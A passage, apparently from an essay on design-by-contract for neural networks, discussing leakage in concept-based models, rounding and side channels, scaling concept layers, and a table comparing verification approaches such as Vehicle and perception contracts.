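Leakage matters for contracts because it makes the second part depend on something outside the contract. Suppose an engineer installs a better concept predictor, which gives both the 9 and the 2 a score of 0 for "4". It meets the stated contract more closely than the old one, but the second part gets more answers wrong. Meyer's rule against hidden clauses forbids this kind of dependence.

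*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that a model whose concept scores are rounded to 0 or 1 has no leakage by definition, as long as the concept predictor learns independently of the task. If the concept predictor and the task predictor were trained together, training could favour a wrong "has wings" label whenever it helped the task predictor reach the right answer.

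The objection to rounding is that it can lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that the loss can be substantial when the second part receives only the concept layer. Many designs therefore add a side channel, which passes extra information to the second part alongside the concepts. Some use further training to remove concept information from the side channel or to make the model rely more on the concepts, but this encourages the separation without guaranteeing it. With a side channel, a statement about the concepts no longer covers everything the second part receives.

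Concept layers have also grown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, whose developers aim for millions. A longer list omits less but makes rounding a weaker safeguard, because ten rounded concepts can pass on at most 10 bits, while 100,000 can pass on up to 100,000. Assurance then depends mostly on showing that each concept matches its name.

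### Which conditions each approach meets

| Approach | Where the boundary is | Who fixes the meaning | Inputs covered | Covers all that other parts use? | Limits side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | edge of the network | the designer | a stated range, with a proof | yes, by the system's proof | yes |
| Perception contract | edge of the network | the designer, for the output only | those like the test data | yes, while the contract holds | yes |
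| Weight-sparse transformer | each neuron and channel | nobody; researchers infer it | those like the test prompts | not shown | almost, by design |
| Concept layer with scores | one layer | the designer, through labels | those like the training data | no, because of leakage | only without a side channel |
| Concept layer with rounding | one layer | the designer, through labels | those like the training data | yes, without a side channel | only without a side channel |

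Vehicle meets every condition, but it treats the network as a single component. Daggitt and colleagues say they know of no practical case in which the system's proof depends on the network's internals, and suggest that a network in such a case could be split into separately specified networks.

A network can be split that way at a concept layer whose values are rounded to 0 or 1. With ten concepts and no side channel, the second part has only 1,024 possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all. This amounts to a proof, and Dijkstra allowed it as an exception to his rule that testing cannot show the absence of bugs. The first part still has to recognise concepts such as wings in a photograph, so its contract is a perception contract, which only data can support.
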